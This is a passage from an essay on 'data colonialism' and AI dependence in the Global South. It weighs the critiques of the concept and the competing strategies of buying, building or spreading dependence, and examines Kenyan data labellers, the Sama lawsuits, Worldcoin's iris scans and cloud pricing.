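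Some people make choices based on bad information. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, Nothias cites a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* finding that, because of technical faults, people in poor countries were paying about $7.8 million a month for access that Facebook was supposed to provide for free. Nothias takes this as a warning about free AI tools. The warning is a good one, but a consumer protection office could act on it without any theory of colonialism.

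Slobodian's other argument about users works less well outside rich countries. More than half of Americans own technology shares, directly or through pensions, so Slobodian calls them "digital creoles", people whom the companies both exploit and enrich. A teacher in Kisumu probably has a pension fund invested mostly in Kenyan government bonds, so this argument against the colonial comparison also reveals a real difference between North and South.

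### Whether the word makes people look helpless

The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 that crude talk of colonialism places formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as mere victims of what outsiders do. Segura and Waisbord give plenty of evidence that Latin Americans have not been passive. Campaigners helped create Brazil's 2014 internet bill of rights, a 2014 law in Uruguay promoting free software, and a 2013 law in Argentina that opened up academic research. Some Indigenous groups have refused to digitise their crafts and fabrics so that companies cannot steal the designs. Many of the campaigners belonged to international organisations and appealed to human rights law, so their work also does not support a picture of the South rejecting Western ideas.

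The best reply is that activists in the Global South did most to develop the term, and Nothias thinks they inspired much of the scholarship. People who organise against a company and call it a coloniser are unlikely to see themselves as helpless.

That is a better defense of the activists than of the academic literature. Of the 51 texts in the Spanish review, 36 had lead authors working in the global North, though this is a better balance than in academic publishing generally. A scholar can also use a word that activists like and still write as if only Google acts. The papers that Veracini and Weaver-Hightower collected help correct this. In one, Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria invent online proverbs that subvert old hierarchies. In another, far-right Australian activists use social media to appropriate Indigenous language.

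### Chinese companies in the picture

Couldry and Mejias criticise Kwet for saying little about Chinese companies in Africa. Segura and Waisbord describe alliances between states and companies in the United States, Russia and China that compete for supremacy. Huawei built much of Africa's mobile network, and Chinese open-weight models now compete with American ones.

The presence of a second great power does not by itself refute the colonial argument. In 1900 Africa had British, French, German, Portuguese and Belgian rulers, and the rivalry among them did not make Africans free. But such rivalry could help a state that was still independent. Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles from several European powers, including Italy, before defeating the Italians at Adwa in 1896. A ministry that can credibly threaten to switch from Microsoft to Huawei is in a similar position, if it can afford to switch.

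China is a bigger problem for the argument from history. It never ruled Kenya, and foreign powers held concessions in its own ports. The United States never ruled Kenya either. If Kenya depends on companies from these two countries and hardly at all on British ones, its dependence does not simply match its colonial history. *A Comprehensive and Critical Literature Review of Dependency Theory* (2025) offers a more flexible account, in which "semi-peripheral" countries such as India, Brazil and China depend on richer powers while dominating poorer neighbours.

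### A word wide enough for Spain

If the commuter in Ohio is subject to data colonialism, it is hard to see who is not. The Spanish review includes work that describes Spain, which once ruled most of Latin America, as an emerging digital colony. Using the same term for Spain and Bolivia does not show how their positions differ. Slobodian grants that the word "empire" can rouse people against polluting data centres or cobalt mining, but thinks it does little to explain them.

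Segura and Waisbord object that companies are much less interested in everybody's data than the theory implies. In 2015 only 54.4 percent of Latin Americans used the internet, and they argue that companies that wanted to turn every human life into data would have connected the rest. Couldry and Mejias accept that data collection is uneven, but answer that American companies were building the connections that would make it possible. Internet use in the region has risen a great deal since, which supports their answer. Old empires were selective too. French officials spoke of *Afrique utile*, the useful part of Africa, and spent little on the rest.

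Couldry and Mejias address the breadth of their theory by distinguishing between describing a worldwide ambition and claiming that it works out the same way everywhere. The distinction is fair, but a general theory still has to exclude something, and "extracting value from human life through data" covers almost all modern advertising.

Catriona Gray thinks the concept of data colonialism rests on too narrow an idea of what colonialism was. In *Between Knowledge and Value*, published by E-International Relations, Gray argues that colonies were places to try out ways of governing people as well as sources of land and resources. Gray prefers the term "dispossession" and asks whom it falls on, pointing out that new uses of data, including biometric identification, have often been tested in humanitarian and displacement settings. This claim is easier to test, because it would be wrong if experimental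 systems were used equally on Danish citizens and on Somali refugees in Denmark.

In *Uneven development*, Halpern similarly asks for studies of specific colonial systems and their archives instead of broad analogies. For example, ships and submarine cables both have to go around the African coast, so a shared route is weak evidence of colonialism. Some scholars note that cables around Africa, including one that Google named after the abolitionist Olaudah Equiano, follow the routes of the Atlantic slave trade. Better evidence would be cables that land in old colonial ports where another town would have served more people.

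### Mukesh Ambani against "data colonisation"

Billionaires can also use the language of anti-colonialism. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, who controls the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, told an investment summit in Gujarat that Gandhi had led India against political colonisation and that Indians now needed a movement against "data colonisation". He wanted control of Indian data to return to India. Few firms stood to gain more from rules that kept foreign companies out, because Reliance's telecoms company, Jio, had more than a quarter of a billion customers.

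Reliance brought foreign companies into Jio. In August 2019 Reliance announced that Jio would build data centres and that Microsoft would run its cloud in them. In April 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $5.7 billion for 9.99 percent of Jio Platforms, the company that holds the telecoms business, and in July Google agreed to pay $4.5 billion for 7.7 percent. Jio later bundled foreign AI products with its phone plans. "Colonisation" may therefore have meant foreign companies doing business in India without Reliance.

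But Ambani's motives do not make the charge false. Indian mill owners profited when nationalists boycotted British cloth, but Britain was still ruling India. Ambani's case does show that describing data collection as plunder leaves open who should own the data once it is back under national control. A national champion can accept the whole diagnosis and ask only to do the extracting itself. Someone who objects only to foreign ownership cannot oppose that, but Couldry and Mejias can, whoever owns the company. So can Kwet, who wants free software and not merely local owners.

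Slobodian suggests the word "comprador" for the local middlemen through whom empires traded and governed. It partly fits Reliance, which gave Facebook and Google access to hundreds of millions of customers. But Reliance kept about two-thirds of Jio Platforms and chose its partners from among many eager investors. Compradors usually had much less bargaining power.

### Market power, dependency, corporate imperialism or interdependence

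Critics who drop the word "colonialism" still need another way to describe what is happening, and the Jio sale is a useful case for comparing the main alternatives.

**Market power** is a seller's ability to keep prices above cost without losing its customers. Economists often measure it with the Lerner index, *(P − MC)/P*, where *P* is the price and *MC* the cost of supplying one more unit. A high index does not prove gouging, because it leaves out fixed costs such as training. Suppose a model company charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $2 to process. The index is 0.8, but if the company also has to recover $7 of training costs from each million tokens, it earns $1, a tenth of the price. Better evidence is whether prices stay above full cost once rivals arrive, and how much a customer has to pay to leave. In the Jio case, a competition authority would ask whether Jio steered its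 customers towards Facebook's WhatsApp, and the answer would not depend on whether Facebook was American.

Dependency theorists would care more about what Jio learned to make. In 2021 Jio and Google released a cheap smartphone that ran on a version of Google's Android, which looks like Cardoso and Faletto's growth without technological control. Jonas Valente and Rafael Grohmann, in Oxford Internet Institute's *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024), also draw on Latin American dependency theorists to move beyond the concept of data colonialism. This tradition has the advantage of counting dependence on China just as much. But critics have long accused dependency theorists, too, of understating what poor countries can do for themselves, so replacing "colonialism" with "dependency" does not resolve Casilli's worry.

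In *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* (2024), the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun prefers the term "corporate imperialism" and calls for more attention to companies and the competition that drives them, and less to states. Companies that run out of room to grow at home look for new markets and cheaper labour abroad. If one country protects its data workers, companies can move the work to another, and if one bans a product, they can sell it elsewhere.

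The firms also try to influence the people who write the rules. Arun watched Facebook's policy chief in Delhi go from a shared workspace with one assistant to a large team with its own plush office within five years. Arun also describes Microsoft's trial of Bing's chatbot in India, where users' complaints about disturbing conversations apparently went unheeded until a *New York Times* columnist described the same behaviour. On this view, the main question after the Jio sale would be whether Facebook gained influence over Indian regulation.

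The weak point of treating companies as the empire is that it reduces the role of states. Nvidia argued against American export controls and still lost sales in China because of them, which is hard to explain on that view.

**Interdependence** means that each side would lose something from a break. In the 1970s, the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished between sensitivity, the harm a sudden change does before a country has adjusted to it, and vulnerability, the harm that remains afterwards. If its model supplier left Kenya, the Nairobi company might need three weeks to switch to another model, which would make it sensitive but not very vulnerable. If every comparable model became unavailable, it would be both. The supplier would lose very little by leaving Kenya, but much more by leaving India. Facebook paid $5.7 billion for a tenth of Jio Platforms, which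 suggests how much it wanted Indian customers.

| Description | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Colonialism | Former colonies get worse terms than other countries of the same size and income | History makes no difference once size and income are the same |
| Market power | Prices stay above full cost, and leaving is expensive | Prices fall towards cost as rivals enter |
| Dependency | Local firms multiply but keep buying their core technology abroad | Local firms move into models, cloud or chips |
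| Corporate imperialism | Companies shape the law, or shift work and risky products to places with weak rules | Governments, including the companies' own, regularly overrule them |
| Interdependence | A break would cost both sides a lot | Only the buyer would suffer |

More than one row can be true at once. A company can charge too much, lobby hard and still need its Indian customers.

### Which of the five premises survive

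These criticisms leave the claim of foreign control largely intact, because hardly any of the critics deny it. They mainly complicate it by pointing to Chinese owners and to local partners, such as Reliance, that share in the profits.

Extraction can still be measured, but comparing data to land and oil does not help much. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, points out that data has no raw form, since somebody has to decide what to record and under which categories. Arun compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. That kind of harm and financial loss can each occur without the other.

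One of Arun's examples strengthens the premise about imposed ways of knowing. A dataset built around married couples and their children would misdescribe societies where a woman's ties to the family she was born into matter more. But Gray points out that newer AI systems can take in kinds of knowledge that older ones discarded, so they may exclude fewer people while giving companies more to profit from.

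Countries can lose self-rule to different degrees. A government's freedom to refuse a service, as India refused Free Basics, probably depends on how many customers the country has and whether another supplier is available.

The critics' strongest objection is to the claim that today's dependence continues colonial history. The claim holds up in particular places, such as the South African schools that Kwet studied. It is harder to defend for the Global South as a whole, because South Korea, a former colony, makes memory for Nvidia's chips, and Spain, a former empire, rents its cloud services from American firms.

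## Three answers to dependence: buy, build or spread it

A health minister in Nairobi who is offered an American cloud contract has to decide whether to sign it, whether or not scholars call such dependence colonialism. Advisers who favor buying would tell her to get the best foreign AI soon, so that Kenyan firms can compete in the products that run on it. Those who favor building want Kenya to own the computers, models and data, though they disagree about who in Kenya should own them. Others accept dependence but would spread it over several suppliers and keep control of the few systems that matter most. Many of these advisers stand to gain from what they recommend.

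### Buying the best and competing in applications

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, works in at least 45 countries and makes one of the fullest cases for buying AI. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, more than most governments can afford. They also argue that economic and public value comes from applications, so the gains go to countries whose clinics, tax offices and factories use AI. In their view, a country that refuses foreign AI to protect its independence would fall behind and end up relying on the countries that had adopted it. In the foreword, Blair counts failure to use the best systems among the greatest threats to sovereignty.

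In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on history to argue that countries gain more in the long run from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout the economy than from inventing it first.

Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, has urged this course on India for years. In May 2024 he said India was "not in the arms race to build the next LLM" (a large language model, the kind behind chatbots), according to Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world*. He expects chips, data centres and models to become commodities, sold by many companies in nearly identical form at prices close to cost. Profit would then go to application makers, he told a Delhi forum in August, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). The Swahili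 assistant shows this effect on a small scale, since a cheaper model let the Nairobi company keep far more of each subscription.

Nilekani does care who makes AI tools. He has praised a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that provides them in 22 Indian languages, and he wants AI to be affordable in rupees rather than dollars (Business Today, 2026). Rupee prices would spare Indian firms the exchange-rate risk that the Nairobi company faces.

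Careful buyers also distinguish between kinds of dependence. Song and colleagues call a country a "taker" if it adopts a complete foreign system that it cannot change or audit, and a "maker" if it negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology, as Brazil did with its Chinese partners in joint AI laboratories. They advise governments to combine their country's demand so that suppliers have a reason to compete for it. Some countries go further and side with either the United States or China. The UAE got American chips by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) says such alignment brings speed and stability, but warns that the junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

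The interests of those who favor buying are fairly easy to trace. Nilekani is chairman of Infosys, which installs and runs software for other companies and would profit if models were cheap and applications valuable. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Ball previously helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which aims to export American AI.

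The Blair Institute's largest known backer is Larry Ellison, founder of the American database and cloud company Oracle. Ellison gave it $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has since pledged another $218 million, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025). The reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most anonymously. Some described promoting Oracle to governments, and one feared that countries would be trapped in systems that were free at first and cost money later. Kenyan officials heard the pitch so often that they joked about "uncle Larry", a former senior employee recalled in Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*. Rwanda, where the institute has worked for more than 15 years, advertised in 2021 for a cheaper database system because Oracle's licences and support cost too much.

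The institute denies that it advocates for Oracle or any other supplier, and says that governments choose for themselves. Some of the witnesses had left in anger, and the Rwandan tender does not show that the institute sold Rwanda anything. Song and colleagues also warn against lock-in and recommend systems that work with other suppliers' products, advice that Oracle probably would not have wanted. Still, a think tank with this donor was unlikely to tell governments to stop renting American cloud services.

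Buying works if suppliers keep selling and compete enough to hold prices near cost. It also requires that a Kenyan firm with a good product can keep its customers after the model's owner launches a rival product. The case for buying would collapse if prices rose faster than benefits once ministries had reorganised their work around a model. It would also weaken if early adopters had no more output and no better public services than similar countries that waited.

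### Building through the state and national firms

India has not simply taken Nilekani's advice. It decided to produce its own language model through a programme called BharatGen, according to ISAS (2026), a South Asia institute in Singapore. At a summit in Delhi in February, Reliance said it was ready to invest $110 billion over seven years in "sovereign" AI infrastructure (another ISAS paper, 2026). The same month, the government announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centres, so India is buying and building at once. Brazil plans to spend about 23 billion reais on its national AI plan by 2028, Tanner and colleagues report.

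The argument for building is largely about learning. Engineers who have trained a model can judge a foreign one, adapt it and bargain over its price, and much of that skill comes only from training models. Private firms spend too little on teaching these engineers because competitors can hire them away, so the state has to pay. Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a direct reply to Nilekani, adds that good models now depend more on innovation than on endless resources, and that India is well placed to innovate.

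Taiwan is the favorite example of people who want countries to build their own technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The example is a good one, but it was chosen because Taiwan succeeded, and people rarely mention the chip industries that failed.

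Economists have an old test for projects of this kind. The new industry must eventually survive without help, and its later gains must repay that help. Suppose a national cloud costs Kenya $60 million a year more than renting abroad for five years, then saves $40 million a year. Recovering the $300 million would take another seven and a half years, even without interest. AI chips become obsolete sooner than that, so the $40 million must be the saving after paying for replacements.

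Building frontier models costs far more. Anton Leicht, who argued for adoption with Ball, also thinks that middle powers should build them together. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years, more than three times Kenya's yearly output. For most of the Global South, then, building means a domestic cloud and smaller models, often adapted from somebody else's.

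National companies such as Reliance would own much of what gets built, and ministers like to open data centres. The American chipmaker Nvidia gains too, because nearly every national project needs its chips, and it is among the most energetic promoters of independence from American companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence.

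New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) calls much of what passes for AI sovereignty "political theater" that hides continued dependence. Song and colleagues describe foreign firms selling "sovereignty as a service", which adds a local data centre and some legal assurances to the same foreign technology. Tanner and colleagues warn that even when the control is real, a government that runs its country's AI can use it against its own citizens.

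Builders of this kind assume that national ownership brings control, and that domestic skills will improve faster than the leading technology does. Both assumptions would look wrong if, after several years, national clouds and models still depended on the same foreign suppliers for chips, software and repairs, or if the ministries that paid for a national model quietly kept using an American one.

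### Building for common ownership

For Kwet, a Reliance data centre would leave users dependent on a different company. His 2019 article calls for technology that its users control directly. That means free software, and services that run on many small computers instead of one company's cloud. Under this approach, a South African school would keep its pupils' records on its own server, and pupils could examine the code of the programs they learn on.

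Kwet's later essay *Digital Ecosocialism* (2022) goes much further. It proposes phasing out intellectual property, bringing cables, data centres and platforms into common ownership, replacing private investment in technology with public funding, and banning forced advertising. These remedies follow from Kwet's view that power comes from owning code and machines. On that view, moving ownership from firms in California to firms in Mumbai would give users no more power than they had before.

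Other writers on digital justice are more doubtful that poor countries should compete at all. Renata Avila, a Guatemalan lawyer, lists three obstacles. Engineers and other resources are scarce, partly because people emigrate. Trade law exposes a small country to lawsuits if it favours domestic products. There is also little money for experiments. Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2025), in *Resistance Technologies*, repeat Avila's list and add that a successful copy of an American product would probably share its faults. They prefer tools that protect people from surveillance and suit places where resources are short.

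*How to Build a Sovereign AI Stack* contains a more moderate plan, in which coalitions of countries would run a basic AI service as a public utility and companies could sell premium services on top of it. The plan is modelled on public payment systems that let customers reach their accounts at several banks through one phone app.

Few of these writers have anything to sell, and they have no donor like Ellison, so their motives are easier to trust but their plans are harder to fund. A school's server, for example, still needs maintenance in its fifth year, after the grant has run out.

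Advocates of common ownership assume that the public will fund and maintain shared technology, that people will use it, and that shared ownership will make it behave differently. South Africa's acceptance of Microsoft's free licences casts doubt on the second assumption, though Kwet would attribute it to the industry's influence on officials' thinking. A fairer test would be to run an adequately funded public service alongside commercial ones for several years. If users still left it, that would be strong evidence against this position. The plan also has a weakness specific to AI, because companies train most of the strong open-weight models. A university in Kampala can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it depends on companies such as Alibaba and Meta to release newer ones.

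### Spreading the dependence

Tanner and colleagues think hardly any country can own every layer of AI, and they recommend "managed interdependence". Under this approach, a government asks four questions about each layer. Would a failure there stop everything else? Could the government improve its position within about three to five years? Are there real alternatives, or does one firm or country dominate? Where dependence is unavoidable, could contracts, second suppliers or better design reduce the exposure?

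The Kenyan health minister could work through this in an afternoon. Chips are critical and Kenya cannot make them within five years, so the most she can do is rent computing from more than one cloud provider. Patient records are just as critical, but the ministry can keep them on its own servers in a format that other software can read. Models have several substitutes, so she can require software that lets a second model take over, and have someone test the switch twice a year. The ministry would own little, but a supplier that raised prices or left would do much less damage.

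Luca Belli, a law professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, sets out this position clearly in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026). He treats sovereignty as a capacity that rests on three pillars. Agency is the ability to make choices that matter while depending on others, such as changing supplier, setting conditions or adapting a system to local languages. Interoperability means common standards that let systems from different makers work together, which makes changing supplier affordable. Openness, in code and infrastructure, lowers the cost of entry for newcomers.

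Belli is wary of openness as a goal in itself. Dominant firms often build open components into closed products and keep most of the value, and a state without people who can modify open code stays dependent on those who can. Belli judges any "sovereign" project by whether it widens a country's choices, reduces lock-in and keeps things open without creating new vulnerabilities. A local cloud that relies on a foreign provider would probably fall short by these measures.

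In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) think that rules and standards are too weak without some hardware behind them. In what they call the "N−2 problem", only two of the world's *N* countries, the United States and China, can aim at the whole stack, and the rest depend on one or both. The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models convinced them that a dependent country needs a modest pool of compute shared with others. They compare this pool to a spare wheel that could keep essential services going while the country negotiates.

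A fallback is a kind of insurance. If *p* is the chance of losing access in a given year, *L* the loss without a fallback and *l* the loss with one, the fallback is worth any yearly cost below *p*(*L* − *l*). Suppose the chance is 5 percent and a cut-off would cost Kenya's hospitals $400 million without a fallback and $100 million with one. The fallback would then be worth up to $15 million a year. A fallback for a tool that drafts ministers' speeches would be worth less than a hundredth of that, which is why this school wants control only where it matters most.

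Spreading dependence across suppliers also works better when they are unlikely to fail together. If two suppliers each have an independent 5 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing both is 0.25 percent. If both are American and obey the same order from Washington, it is still 5 percent. So a country that uses both Amazon and Google has some protection against high prices and breakdowns, but hardly any against the US government. For that, it would need a Chinese supplier or an open-weight model on its own machines. These are available. Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, and American ones 15.8 percent, according to Tanner and colleagues.

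Relying on both the United States and China has its own risks. Kazakhstan attracts investment from both countries but is in a "very precarious spot", according to *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

Pooling has a similar weakness. Ten countries that share a computing cluster divide the cost, but one American order could cut off all ten on the same day. García-Herrero and Dutta also point out that a member with enough compute of its own has a reason to stop sharing it while still benefiting from the group's bargaining power. Their model is Airbus, for which Britain made the wings and other European countries made other parts, but they acknowledge that Airbus was unusually successful. Of the seven economies they score, only India belongs to the Global South. It is not clear what Uganda would contribute, or why the other members would reserve a share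 of the cluster for it.

Belli also concedes that lasting cooperation between unequal states is hard, and looks to international organisations and development banks to help. He gives a crucial role to the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group based in Riyadh. He had written a report for it the month before, *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (Belli, 2026).

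The other advocates have interests too. Brookings receives money from the chipmaker TSMC and from the American cloud companies, which lose less business when a customer mixes suppliers than when it builds its own cloud. The forum behind the study by Tanner and colleagues brings together officials from seven governments, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. García-Herrero works at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank funded by European governments and large companies. The partnership she and Dutta propose would centre on the European Union's rules.

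This position would be wrong if suppliers usually withdrew together, if changing supplier stayed expensive despite common standards, or if members left the pool as soon as Washington or Beijing offered them something better.

### Five questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI progresses and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, buyers can change supplier easily, and a national model based on open weights is nearly as good as any other. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the motive and the means to ration access. A country's best protection is then to hold a place in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. Chile's copper or Indonesia's nickel might provide some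 leverage, but most poor countries have nothing comparable.

The rest turns on five questions for which there is already evidence.

1. Does more value leave the Global South than AI brings in? Buyers need the answer to be no, or at least need the gains from use to exceed the bill.
2. Why do local AI companies lag behind? If the cause is a shortage of money, skills or electricity, governments can work on it while they buy. If foreign firms use their position to keep newcomers out, buying more from them makes the problem worse.
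3. Can a country be cut off from American AI? The likelier and more damaging a cut-off is, the more a fallback is worth.
4. Do national AI projects reduce dependence, or do they move it to another layer? The national version of building stands or falls on this.
5. Can governments in the Global South set rules for foreign firms? If they can, a country may get much of what it wants without owning the technology. If only large markets can, small ones have to find partners or accept the supplier's terms.

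## Does more value leave the Global South than AI brings in?

A country can spend far more on foreign AI than it earns from it and still come out ahead, just as it can by importing tractors. Extraction would show up in what foreign companies pay for labour and data and what they charge for AI, rather than in the gap between spending and earnings. An American company that hires labellers in Nairobi sends money to Kenya, and the complaint is that it pays them too little.

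### How a labelling contract works

In late 2021 OpenAI needed many labelled examples to train a filter to recognise violent, sexual and hateful text. It hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Sama's employees read passages supplied by OpenAI and marked the kind of abuse each one contained, and more senior employees checked the marks. The labellers earned a wage and had no share in the filter that OpenAI trained on their work.

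*TIME* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Over a nine-hour shift, Sama would receive $112.50 and the person reading $12 to $18.

Sama replied that the fee also had to cover its buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers, and much of that spending was in Kenya too. So the figures show how little of the fee reached the labeller, but not how much of it left the country.

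Whether $1.32 an hour is a bad wage depends on the comparison. The lowest-paid labellers, who read descriptions of child abuse, earned less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. American platforms were advertising about $20 an hour for similar work at home. A dollar buys two to three times as much in Kenya, which narrows that gap considerably but doesn't close it. MIT economists ran a randomised study of a Sama programme that trained poor young people in Nairobi and referred them for jobs. They reported in 2021 that people who received both training and referrals went on to earn more, which suggests such jobs can be better than the alternatives even if they are underpaid.

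Economists measure underpayment with the markdown, the counterpart of the Lerner index for prices. If an hour of work adds *V* to what the employer earns and the wage is *w*, the markdown is *(V − w)/V*. A labeller who adds $5 an hour and earns $1.50 has a markdown of 70 percent. Competition among many employers should push the wage up towards *V*. But no outsider knows *V* for a labelled paragraph, because it depends on how much the filter adds to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

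The workers' bargaining power is easier to observe, and they have little. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers with almost no warning. In 2023, 34 of the 36 Filipino freelancers the *Washington Post* interviewed said the same platform had delayed, cut or cancelled their payments. After moderators in Kenya sued Meta, reporters found moderators in Accra working on its content for a contractor whose base pay was about £64 a month. This is the movement between countries that Arun described.

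Pay does not seem to have improved much. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports from Nairobi that data workers often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a labelling company. He then worked a second job, playing an AI companion in sexual chats with lonely strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements.

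At one of the association's meetings, a speaker named Angela compared the AI companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which ran what is now her country until Britain took it over in 1895. "We are just products, part of their operation," she said.

### Lawsuits and the end of Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was a foreign company and had not employed him. The labour court rejected that argument in 2023, as did the Court of Appeal in September 2024. About 185 other moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. In December 2024 their lawyers filed reports from a psychiatrist who had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators.

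Any account of what leaves Kenya should include the moderators' diagnoses. A moderator who cannot work for two years loses her wages, and her family or a public hospital pays for her care, while the contract price stays the same. Economists call this an external cost. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard*, describes more than 100 former outsourcing workers who are still seeking accountability.

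In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, with the litigation unresolved, it told creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A supporter of the lawsuits could say that the business had only been viable because it left its workers to bear the harm. A critic could answer that over a thousand people lost jobs they had preferred to the alternatives. Both could be right. The liquidation makes the claims against Meta more important to the moderators, since a bankrupt contractor is unlikely to be able to pay them much compensation.

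Neither announcement gives automation as a reason, but AI is taking over some of this work. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than American crowd workers on most tasks, for less than a third of a cent per label. Developers now routinely use one model to grade another's answers. TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024, many of them in Malaysia, while it moved more of its moderation to AI. The people AI companies still hire to train models are increasingly doctors, lawyers and programmers, some of whom earn in an hour what a Nairobi labeller earned in a week. Kenya may lose even its badly paid labelling jobs.

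### Iris scans for 7,000 shillings

In July 2023 thousands of Kenyans queued at a Nairobi conference centre to have Worldcoin, now called World, scan their irises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project to distinguish people from bots online. Each person received 25 units of its cryptocurrency, worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. About 350,000 Kenyans had signed up when the government suspended the scans in early August.

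Personal data rarely has a price, and this is one of the few cases in which a company publicly offered one. If everybody had sold their tokens at that rate, the total would have been about $17 million. But it was a poor example of a market price, because a single buyer set it and paid in a currency it had issued itself. The sellers often needed the cash and had no way to judge what a permanent record of their eyes might be worth later.

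The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that brings constitutional cases, took Worldcoin to court. In May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court ruled that the company had broken Kenya's data protection law by failing to assess the risks properly beforehand and by offering people cryptocurrency to induce their consent. She ordered it to delete the biometric data within seven days under the data protection commissioner's supervision.

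The judge objected to buying consent in that way at all, rather than ruling that 7,000 shillings was too little. A calculation of gains and losses cannot capture that objection. The ruling supports Kwet and the others on what foreign companies will do if nobody stops them, but it is also evidence that such companies can be stopped.

Most personal data leaves the Global South without anyone offering to pay for it. When a Kenyan shopkeeper pastes a supplier's letter into a free chatbot, she gets a useful reply and the company may get a training example. Ten million such letters might be worth a lot, but she can sell only her own, which is worth almost nothing.

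### Payments for cloud, software and intellectual property

In the Nairobi payment example, 270 of every 580 shillings went abroad. No government statistic gives that share for a whole country, because AI has no separate line in the balance of payments, the official record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Rent for cloud servers counts as a computer service. A licence to reproduce and sell another company's software counts as a charge for intellectual property, along with drug patents and film rights. Statisticians may miss a student's chatbot subscription if they rely on surveys of large companies.

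Even broad trade categories show that the balance differs across the Global South. The United States earned more than $130 billion from intellectual property charges in 2023 and paid out less than half as much. India pays foreigners more than $10 billion a year in these charges, several times what it receives. But India also exported $257 billion of services over computer networks in 2023, mostly software, consulting and office work, making it the world's fourth-largest exporter of such services by the World Trade Organization's count. All of Africa accounted for about 1 percent of the world total. India is therefore a large net seller of digital work that buys its tools abroad, while most African countries buy the tools and sell little digital work.

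The figures can also mislead because companies bill customers through affiliates in other countries. Google's cloud contracts with African and European customers generally run through a company in Ireland, and Amazon's through one in Luxembourg. Suppose a Kenyan bank pays an Irish affiliate $100,000 a year for cloud services, and the affiliate pays a sister company in Nairobi $10,800 for marketing that costs $10,000 to provide. Kenya's statistics would show an import from Ireland and a small export to it, but no payment to America. The sister company would owe Kenyan tax on its $800 profit.

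Cloud prices are easier to judge. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion, a margin of 37 percent. That is high for a business that buys so much equipment, and it suggests that customers pay well above cost. Danish customers pay that margin too, so by the test in the comparison of market power with colonialism, it is evidence for market power rather than colonialism.

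### Who uses AI, and at what price

The price of using the models has fallen. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. At those prices, a shopkeeper's question like the one in the Nairobi example, with 1,000 tokens in and 250 out, would have cost 4.5 cents. Sixteen months later OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which users of the Arena site preferred to GPT-4 in conversation, and the same question cost 0.03 cents, a 150-fold drop. A company with a secure hold on its customers does not usually cut its prices that much. Developers could raise prices again once weaker rivals have gone, as Kwet expected of Uber, but open-weight models make that harder.

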